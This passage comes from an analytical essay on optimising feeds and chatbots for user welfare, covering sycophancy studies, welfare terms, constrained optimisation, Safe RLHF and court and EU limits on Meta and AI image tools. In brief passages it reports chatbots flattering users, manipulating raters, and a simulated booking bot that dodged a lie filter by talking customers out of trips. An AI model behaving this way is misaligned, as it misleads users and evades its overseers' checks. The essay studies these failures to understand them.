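Sycophancy was not confined to that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of Reddit disputes where forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51% of the time.

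In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a more critical one. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so optimising for ratings or return visits would favour the sycophantic version.

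A three-week experiment provides more direct evidence of a preference shift. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent no less time with other people.

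These differences are small, and the change in where people would seek advice came early rather than building up over the three weeks. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) also found no significant difference between sycophantic and other chatbots in how people's use changed over three weeks. Neither result suggests that people want more flattery over time, though this is a short period in which to detect such a change.

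*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* contains the best evidence against the more alarming predictions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, consulting it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the experts surveyed had predicted it would push them apart. A version made more sycophantic had less of this effect but still did not push people apart.

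Conlon and Schwardmann think people extract the useful information from a chatbot's advice and allow for its bias. That may be easier when deciding how to invest than when deciding who was to blame for a quarrel. Their participants also found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, however, 54.6% of people chose a sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones. These results are compatible if people like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also checked 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

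The wording of a rating question can change which answers people prefer. In *LLMs as Oracles*, raters asked for their immediate preference favoured a model's original answers over those of a retrained version. That preference disappeared when raters were asked to take self-discovery into account.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Researchers have developed several measures these tests could use. Cheng and colleagues count how often a model endorses what the user did. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has users rate a chatbot's uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

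These measures assess conversations, so they can't show whether people's wants have changed. To find out, a developer has to ask people what they want before and after weeks of use, and compare groups who used different versions. The ChatGPT trial that Shi and colleagues analysed did much of this with OpenAI's help, although it varied the topic of conversation instead of how flattering the model was. It took a month and enrolled 2,539 people to get 981 usable records. This is far slower than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but well within a large developer's means.

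## Adding welfare to the objective

A click on a video or a quick thumbs-up on an answer is a poor guide to whether it did someone any good. One remedy is to measure a better stand-in for welfare and add it to the system's objective with a weight. This is called a *welfare term*. For example, a feed could score each post by its expected likes and replies, plus ten times the probability that the reader would call it time well spent.

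There is a strong case for adding welfare to the objective. In the resource model, an omitted attribute declines because reducing it does not lower the system's score. A welfare term penalises reductions in welfare. The system can then use everything it has learned about a person to find, among 1,500 posts, the ones that are both engaging and good for that person, which no general rule about content could do. The term affects every ranking decision, including ones the designers never anticipated. It also requires little new engineering, because a system that already predicts fifteen reactions can predict a sixteenth.

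### The four-attribute feed with well-being included

In the example feed of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, true utility was the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, and the proxy objective was the sum of the first two. Suppose the designer adds well-being with a weight *w*:

proxy objective = revenue + quality + w × well-being

The squares of the four values still sum to at most 100, so the proxy is highest when revenue and quality are each 10/√(2 + w²) and well-being is w times that.

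| Weight on well-being | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any optimisation | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.05 | 7.05 | 0 | 0.71 | 14.8 |
| 0.32 | 6.90 | 6.90 | 0 | 2.21 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 5.77 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 0 | 9.05 | 15.1 |

With well-being at full weight in the objective, true utility reaches 17.3 out of a possible 20. At a weight of 0.1 it is 14.8, lower than if the designer had left the feed alone. A weight of 3 is also worse than doing nothing, because it sacrifices too much revenue and quality for well-being. Diversity falls to zero at every weight because the objective still omits it.

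Raising the weight from 0 to 0.32 returns utility to its starting level and costs 2.5% of revenue, while full weight costs 18%. A company might therefore readily accept a small weight but resist one large enough to make the feed better than it was before.

### How platforms measure what users value

The most direct measure is an *item survey*, in which a platform asks a small random sample of viewers about one post or video. Facebook and Instagram have asked whether a post was worth people's time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop where specialists from seven platforms shared findings with academics. Five of the seven platforms were already using item surveys.

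Platforms train a model to predict the answers everyone else would give, much as they predict likes, and add the prediction to the ranking score with its own weight. One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which is weak but usable. If both follow a bell curve, the actual answer for the post with the highest prediction out of 1,500 will on average be about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.4 for a perfect predictor.

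Other measures judge the item without asking its viewers. Paid raters or experts label a sample of posts for qualities such as accuracy or clickbait, and a classifier trained on those labels then labels the rest. Language models can now do some of this labelling. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) used one to label posts from people's own X feeds for 19 values from a standard psychological theory, such as achievement and caring. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024) used classifiers to reorder comments under news articles, and readers found the result more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

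Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over months, can be measured without asking users questions or using raters, and companies want it anyway. But it is a seriously limited measure of welfare. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people return as long as the app leaves them even slightly better off than the alternative, so retention can be high even when the app barely benefits them.

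### Satisfaction surveys at YouTube and Meta

YouTube has repeatedly revised its objective. In 2012 it added watch time to clicks because people were clicking on misleading titles and then leaving. Views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, since people stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube now also measures "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five, and uses a model to predict ratings for everyone who doesn't give one. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommender had focused on satisfaction since 2016.

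The company accepted a large fall in one metric for the sake of a better one. But its account includes no figure for how much satisfaction rose, and no evidence on whether viewers' lives improved.

In a Meta trial reported in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding a user's answer to a model that predicted whether that user would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. They asked other users "Was this video worth your time?", but those answers did not significantly improve the predictions.

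The team then trained a simpler model to predict the answers and used it in the live feed. It raised a video's score if the predicted probability of a favourable answer was above 0.76 and lowered the score if it was below 0.38. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and the rate of likes by 0.17%, while reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. (The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only percentages make sense for a count of sessions.)

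These are small gains for both the company and its users. But a company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention would discard the "worth your time" question, although it comes closer to measuring welfare than a question about coming back. Someone who can't stop watching can truthfully say they are "very likely" to return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish any longer-run value to users.

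### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts from friends and family over posts from businesses and media. One reason Mark Zuckerberg gave was research suggesting that business and media posts did less for people's well-being, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021). The company built the change around a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). A CNN story carried by the American television station KEYT reports that the metric gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of the relationship between the people involved.

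MSI was a new set of weights on engagement and contained no measure of well-being. Facebook justified the weights with a theory about which kinds of engagement are good for people.

Facebook tested the theory by keeping some users on the old ranking for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report from leaked documents that a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between the two groups. In another test that year, the number of people who gave Facebook the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%. The change did more for the company, which had been worried about falling engagement. An internal research note from November 2019 concluded that MSI had quickly helped with that.

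Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties had adapted to the new weights by turning towards outrage and sensationalism, which drew the comments that MSI rewarded, according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Staff warned that the change was making Facebook "an angrier place". Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained in an email that a post that started arguments about race had done well while articles on self-care and animals struggled, as The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from internal documents.

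Facebook defended the change, correctly pointing out that partisan divisions have a long history (*Fox Business' Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The memos don't establish how much of the anger came from the new weights. But the company later stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

An ordinary A/B test would have missed much of this. Publishers write for the platform's whole audience, so when they change what they write, users in both groups of a test see the change. A badly chosen term can therefore look harmless in a test and do damage after launch, while a well-chosen one might do more good than was measured in its test if it leads publishers to write better posts.

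### Small effects and delayed gains

A welfare term can reduce engagement with a platform at first and increase it later. Facebook removed several quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, from the ranking of a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group. A company that relied on two-week tests would have rejected both Facebook's quality terms and YouTube's ranking change.

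Adding narrowly aimed terms to the objective has had measurable effects. In 2020, Facebook began using predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Adding a prediction of which posts people would dismiss raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but did not change general well-being.

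Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. For comparison, leaving Facebook altogether improved emotional well-being by only 0.060 SD in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, so even half that improvement from a new ranking would be a good result. It would also be hard to detect, since a test needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01 SD.

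### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Researchers can use browser extensions to test new rankings without a platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues rearranged the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

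In the table, the first three results are in standard deviations and the last two in minutes per day. An asterisk marks differences from the platforms' own rankings that are significant at the 5% level.

| Alternative ranking | Polarisation | User experience | Well-being | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
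| Raises the same posts and lowers insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Replaces political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Adds posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.38* | +0.19 |

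Polarisation here means liking one's own party more than the other. Across all five alternatives, it fell by 0.027 SD. This includes a change in how warmly people felt towards the two parties, where the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, so there was roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would look this convincing by luck. But the estimates showed a fall for each of the five alternatives, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar narrowing of 2.1 points.

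The user-experience index combines questions about the past two weeks, such as whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection or seen something that upset them. It fell by 0.038 SD on average, mainly because of the news and stereotype rankings. A feed can therefore make people slightly less hostile to their opponents while making their experience slightly worse.

The researchers measured well-being by asking how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives, and they found no detectable change. The average effect was −0.003 SD, with a plausible range from about −0.04 to +0.03. This is weak evidence against adding welfare terms, because the alternatives targeted polarisation and news knowledge rather than well-being. Exposure was also low, because participants spent less than nine minutes a day on the three sites on their computers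 and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones.

The effect on time spent differed by platform. Four of the alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook, by up to 8%, but four increased time on X, by up to 16%. X's own ranking evidently did not keep desktop users on the platform longest, so a platform can sometimes improve its feed without reducing the time they spend there. The paper's combined figures for time are less reliable, because they match the figures for the first two rankings alone, even though the samples differ.

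A longer study might reveal more about well-being if it changed users' feeds in response to what they valued. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes such a study, which outside researchers designed with Meta, in which Facebook's feed responds to volunteers' feedback over several months.

### Whether survey answers are a better proxy

A survey answer is itself a proxy, and optimisation can exploit its flaws too. Platforms have found that answers differ greatly depending on whether people are asked if a post makes them angry or if it would make other people angry. Respondents also tend to choose four or five on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" with three grades of praise in between.

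Honest answers can also be a poor guide. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so in such cases it lets judgments about accuracy override satisfaction. When Milli and colleagues ranked a timeline by users' stated preferences, it was more one-sided than Twitter's. Chatbots trained on ratings have learned to manipulate the people who rate them. A company can also choose the question to suit its purpose. Former employees say Facebook settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

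An imperfect welfare term can still be useful if its flaws differ from those of engagement. Suppose that engagement and survey answers each have a correlation of 0.5 with welfare, and that their errors are unrelated. Their average then has a correlation of 0.63 with welfare. In Bakhshi and colleagues' data, answers about returning shared little information with the usual engagement signals. However, their ranker uses predicted answers, which a model calculates partly from predicted engagement and past behaviour, so these predictions probably lose some of the independence that makes a survey valuable.

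### People who do not answer

Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region and activity to identify the kinds of people who rarely respond, and gave their answers extra weight. This cannot correct for differences the company does not observe, such as depression. Engagement logs can also be unrepresentative, because a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the clicks and comments. A random survey at least gives less active users a chance to answer.

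A more serious difficulty is that a model trained on everyone's answers learns mostly what suits the majority. A dieting video might earn good ratings from nearly all its viewers but be dangerous to one with an eating disorder. Platforms can partly address this by focusing on reducing harm to the users most at risk. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on a YouTube recommender that tried to reduce exposure to "unhealthy" content among the 5% of users who were most exposed to it, rather than average exposure. This is much closer to what reducing suffering requires, although the platform must first be able to recognise the harmful videos.

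### Who chooses the weights

Someone has to decide how to weigh one good against another. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news reduced polarisation but worsened people's experience, and no further data could show whether that was an improvement overall. A company that makes such decisions for billions of people exercises a kind of political power, even if its intentions are good.

Leaving welfare out of the objective is still a decision, because it amounts to giving welfare a weight of zero. Few people would defend that weight. Companies could publish their weights and consult the people affected, or let users choose for themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested letting users choose in experiments with 141 and 250 people. Participants could tell a feed ranked by their chosen values from X's usual one, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. The order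 of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order (average rank correlation 0.06), so X's ranking poorly reflected the values these people chose.

Letting users set their own weights doesn't always protect other people. A user who gives no weight to kindness may enjoy a feed full of attacks on people who have no say in how that feed works.

### When the objective includes everything

Cross and colleagues show that optimising an objective can end badly even when the objective includes every attribute. Their example is an AI agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant and prepares its meals. Its developers have trained it to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. With a fixed budget, it can make many cheap meals or fewer good ones. Cross and colleagues prove that, for every efficient way of dividing the budget, some objective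 that rises with both quantities ranks that division above all others. One such division serves the maximum number of meals and leaves customers with no satisfaction.

A small error in a weight can cause this. Suppose revenue and well-being must add up to 10, and true utility is √revenue + √well-being, so each extra unit of either adds less than the last. The best split is five of each, for a utility of 4.47. If the objective is revenue + 0.9 × well-being, the system puts everything into revenue and utility falls to 3.16. At a weight of 1.1, it puts everything into well-being and utility is again 3.16.

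The remedy in this example is to change the objective's shape. With √revenue + 0.9 × √well-being, the same 10% error in the weight leads to a split of about 5.5 and 4.5, and utility falls by only about 0.1%. Ranking scores that add up weighted probabilities, as Twitter's did, lack this protection because they trade one reaction for another at a fixed rate. Any objective that rises with everything people value at least avoids pure waste, since the system will make any improvement that doesn't reduce anything else they value.

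### An example from dairy breeding

Dairy breeders have decades of experience adding a missing term. In the second half of the twentieth century, American breeders selected Holstein cattle mainly for milk yield. Yield more than doubled, partly through better feeding, and cows became harder to get pregnant, in part because some of the genes that raise yield reduce fertility. In 2003 the US Department of Agriculture introduced a fertility score for bulls, based on their daughters' pregnancies, and added it to its main breeding index. The genetic decline in fertility levelled off and later partly reversed, while milk yield kept rising. This is encouraging for welfare terms based on noisy surveys, because fertility records are also very noisy and only a small part of the variation between cows is genetic. But the index weights traits by their value to farmers, so it could account for infertility,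 which costs farmers money, while having no term for a cow's pain. For a long time, lameness, which is common and painful, affected the index only indirectly, for example through scores for the shape of cows' feet and legs.

### Whether companies would adopt a welfare term

Platforms have a similar reason to add only the terms that make money. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that dominant social networks earn their money from advertisers and face so little competition that they don't need to give users a better feed. Users stay because the people they know are there, even if they would prefer a rival's design.

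Trial evidence partly answers this objection. Quality terms increased activity at Facebook and YouTube once they had been in place long enough, and Meta's survey term slightly increased visits within two weeks. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop had found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although others did not. A purely self-interested company should therefore adopt some welfare terms, and probably more than it would based on its short tests alone. But it would have no commercial reason to raise their weight past the point where better feeds stop bringing people back. In the four-attribute feed, a company interested only in revenue would never choose the weight that is best for everyone.

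Cooper and Arnao propose stronger antitrust enforcement, limits on manipulative design and data collection, and rules that make networks work with one another, so that people can leave one without losing their contacts. TikTok's success casts some doubt on the idea that competition would help, because YouTube and Instagram responded with similar feeds that also aim at engagement. Cooper and Arnao point out that these rivals all depend on advertising and so have the same incentives. If that is the explanation, new competitors would help mainly if they earned money another way, such as from subscriptions.

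## Constraints on what the system may do

A system with a welfare term in its objective can still sacrifice welfare for enough engagement. A *constraint* is a limit that the system must satisfy regardless of what it would gain by breaking it. Limits appeal to courts and regulators partly because nobody has to decide how many likes an hour of lost sleep is worth. But a limit on average harm is a welfare term in another form, and most limits still depend on someone measuring the harm.

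### A limit on average harm

In constrained optimisation, the designer asks the system to

maximise E(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

Here π is the system's policy for choosing what to show, E(π) is the expected engagement, H(π) is the expected harm, and d is the most harm the designer will accept. Mathematicians usually solve such problems by combining the goal and the limit into one quantity, the *Lagrangian*:

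L = E(π) − λ(H(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is the penalty per unit of harm. Since λd is the same for every policy, maximising L is the same as maximising engagement minus λ times harm. If harm means lost welfare, this objective includes welfare with weight λ.

The equivalence holds under standard convexity conditions. Mixing two policies must give another policy the system could use, with at least the average of their engagement and at most the average of their harm. Some policy must also do less harm than the limit d. Then, for some value of λ, the best policy under the limit also maximises L. A feed that can pick at random between two rankings meets the mixing conditions.

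The designer does not have to work out λ in advance. The system can start with λ at zero and adjust it after each round:

new λ = old λ + step × (measured harm − d), or zero if that is negative

The price of harm rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose a feed has three possible rankings.

| Ranking | Engagement | Harm | Score with a penalty of 1 per unit of harm |
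|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A system with a fixed penalty of 1 chooses B, and so does a system with no penalty but a cap of 2 on harm. With the adjustment rule, a cap of 2 and a step of 0.1, the system first chooses A. A's harm exceeds the cap by 3, so λ rises by 0.3 a round. After three rounds λ is 0.9 and B scores highest. B's harm equals the cap, so λ stops changing.

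A fixed penalty and a cap respond differently when circumstances change. If A's engagement rises from 10 to 12, the system chooses A under a penalty of 1, but the cap still rules A out. If B's harm rises from 2 to 2.1, a system that must pick a single ranking under the cap has to switch to C, losing three units of engagement because of a tenth of a unit of harm. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) analyses this choice. Roughly, a cap is better when harm gets steeply worse beyond it, and a penalty is better when the cost of complying rises steeply. This favours caps for severe suffering and penalties for mild annoyance.

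### Harm that goes undetected

Both methods act on measured harm. In the next table, the platform detects the same share of the harm from every ranking.

| Share of harm detected | Measured harm (A, B, C) | Scores with a penalty of 1 (A, B, C) | Choice with the penalty | Choice with a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 6, 5 | B | B |
| 50% | 2.5, 1, 0 | 7.5, 7, 5 | A | B |
| 30% | 1.5, 0.6, 0 | 8.5, 7.4, 5 | A | A |

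The penalty stops working when detection falls below two thirds, and the cap stops working at 40%. The cap is more robust here, but only if the system must choose one ranking. If it can alternate, at 50% detection it can show A two thirds of the time and B the rest. Measured harm then averages exactly 2, and true harm averages 4.

A designer who knew that the platform detected half the harm could halve the cap or double the penalty. But estimating the detected share requires finding the harm the platform missed. That share can also shrink under optimisation, because options whose harm is hard to detect incur a smaller penalty. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues trained a simulated booking chatbot. After they filtered out its lies about failed bookings, it learned to talk customers out of their trips instead.

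### Limits that one weight cannot replace

The equivalence applies to a limit on average harm, and a limit for each person works differently. In the earlier example, the new ranking makes 990 users better off by one unit of welfare and ten worse off by 50. Average harm is half a unit, so the ranking meets an average limit of one unit but violates a limit of five units for any one person. With a limit for each person, the Lagrangian has a separate λ for every person, and low harm to one user does not permit more harm to another.

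Nobody can observe how each user would have fared under a different feed, so a practical limit of this kind usually caps exposure. For example, a platform could limit how many posts about self-harm it recommends to one person in a week. Such a cap could have applied to Molly Russell's feed even if these posts were rare in the average feed.

A designer can also forbid a class of outputs. If the system can recognise those outputs, a ban needs less measurement than a cap on harm, because nobody has to estimate how much harm each output does. A nude image, for example, is much easier to recognise than a post that will make a particular reader miserable. Designers must still check how often their filter fails.

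A requirement to get permission first is harder to enforce, because a filter that examines only an edited photograph cannot detect whether the person pictured agreed to the edit. If the requirement works like Nozick's side constraints, a cap on the total number of violations cannot replace it, because a cap would permit one violation to prevent two.

### Training language models under a limit

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to a language model in *Safe RLHF*. Their raters compared answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments, with costs above zero meaning that an answer was harmful. They then trained the language model to maximise reward while keeping average cost below a limit, adjusting λ during training.

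After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and evaluators also found the answers more helpful. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and had little safety training, so it had plenty of room to improve.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but settled for a limit on the average harm score because it was easier to optimise. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) identified a problem with this compromise, which they call "safety compensation". Suppose four answers have a harm score of −3 and a fifth scores +10. The average is −0.4, so the model satisfies a limit of zero by being overly cautious four times and dangerous once.

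Their method penalises violations prompt by prompt, so caution on one prompt cannot offset harm on another. In the example, the four cautious answers count as zero and the harmful one still counts as 10. In their experiments, this produced safe answers to more prompts than methods that limited the average. It brings training closer to a limit for each person. But both approaches rely on a cost model that judges the text of an answer, and neither can detect harm that appears only after someone acts on the advice.

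### New Mexico's order against Meta

Legislators and courts can impose limits a company would not choose for itself. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set a penalty of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then considered, without a jury, whether Facebook and Instagram were also a *public nuisance*, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares. On 6 August he ruled that they were (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

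Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but may not close it or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. Smoke is a good example of an omitted attribute, since it costs the factory nothing until someone makes the owner pay. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because inspectors can measure smoke separately from the factory's goods, whereas much of the harm from a feed comes from the posts themselves and their order.

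The judge relied partly on health scientist Zachary Ward's analysis of a state survey. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that the research did not establish causation. Their objection has some force, since this kind of analysis can adjust only for differences between children that the survey recorded. Ward's estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's. The judge accepted in the order that other companies contributed and that Meta's platforms have real benefits.

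Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had asked for a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years because a longer one would have paid to treat harms that do not yet exist. He reduced the sum further to account for the part other companies had played. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* likens the result to Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up contaminated land.

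The fund pays for harm already under way. Other parts of the order limit what Meta may do, using most of the kinds of limit described above.

| What the order requires | Kind of limit |
|---|---|
| At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined for each user under 18 | Limit for each person |
| No recommending under-18s' accounts to adults they are not connected to | Forbidden output |
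| No romantic or sexual chatbot conversations with under-18s | Forbidden output |
| No push notifications to under-18s at night or in school hours, apart from messages and urgent alerts | Forbidden output |
| No like counts for under-18s unless a parent agrees | Permission first |

The time limit averages three hours a day. According to evidence at the trial, the heaviest 1% of Facebook's teenage users in New Mexico spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month. The limit would cut their use by more than a third. Hours are easy to count but are a crude proxy for harm. The limit would not help a teenager who scrolls from midnight to two every night, or one whom a blackmailer contacts for ten minutes a day.

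The state also wanted changes to Meta's algorithms. Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, had testified that Meta could give safety and well-being more weight, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over longer periods. Biedscheid refused to order any changes to the algorithms' design. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought granting them would interfere with the business as much as putting a factory into receivership. The changes would also affect how the platforms display content, which would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230.

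He did not restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, for similar reasons, although he found that they help make the apps "irresistibly compelling" for many adolescents. Meta's competitors use these features too, and he had no power over companies outside the case. He wrote that a rule for the whole industry would have to come from legislators or the executive. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh quoted in ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), was disappointed because she thinks these features have contributed a great deal to problematic use.

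The refusal was only partial. Biedscheid found that the most serious risk of exploitation came from algorithms recommending adults and adolescents to each other, and his ban on recommending teenagers' accounts does change what those algorithms may produce. The main difference is that an outsider can check whether the ban is followed. An investigator can establish whether Instagram recommended a 14-year-old's account to a stranger, but not whether its ranker gives enough weight to well-being. The judge rejected an independent monitor partly on the same ground, because the state had not said what standard the monitor would apply.

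Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The order applies only in New Mexico, and its five-year term pauses during appeals if Meta posts a bond.

Meta's August settlement with other states goes further in some ways. A company can agree to terms that a court might lack the power to impose. Meta (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s, a block on its feeds from midnight to six, and an option to turn off autoplay. But parents can lift the two-hour limit, whereas the New Mexico limit is mandatory. Most terms last ten years, and an independent auditor will check compliance annually for five. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

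### Limits in European law

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned anyone from selling, deploying or using in the EU an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. It came after Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images earlier that year.

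The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), requires "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the making of the image. The law therefore forbids the image unless permission is obtained first. This protects the person in the picture, who may never have used the system. Clicking to accept a website's terms would not meet this standard, nor would the user's assurance that the subject doesn't mind.

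Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before putting a system on the market, as Kitson reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). A provider can rarely verify what the person in a photograph agreed to, so the safest course is to refuse all nudifying edits of real people, including edits those people want.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent such apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks.

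The Commission has had more difficulty with addictive design, which it pursues under the Digital Services Act. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could lead to compulsive use. It also said TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission also opened a case against Meta in May 2024 that covers addictive behaviour and "rabbit hole" effects among minors on Facebook and Instagram.

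The Commission took two years to reach that preliminary finding on TikTok, but it resolved a narrower case in under four months. In 2024 the TikTok Lite app began rewarding people in France and Spain with points for watching videos, and TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU. A points scheme is easy to recognise and remove, whereas identifying "addictive design" requires judging the combined effect of many features. TikTok also had much less to lose by giving up the scheme than by redesigning its main app.

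### Free expression

Ranking determines which speech people see, so limits on it can restrict speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the United States Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of other people's posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. But it expressly left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond solely to how users behave. A feed that only maximises predicted engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one whose owner enforces editorial standards. Biedscheid did not test that argument. He chose limits on notifications, hours and like counts because they affect the presentation of posts least.

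Filters also block lawful speech by mistake. Suppose that 1% of a million requests to an image editor are unlawful, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 2% of lawful requests. It stops 9,500 unlawful requests and 19,800 lawful ones. Most people would accept those mistakes to block sexual images of real people. They would be much harder to accept for posts about depression, because some of the blocked posts would be from people asking for help.

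### Evasion

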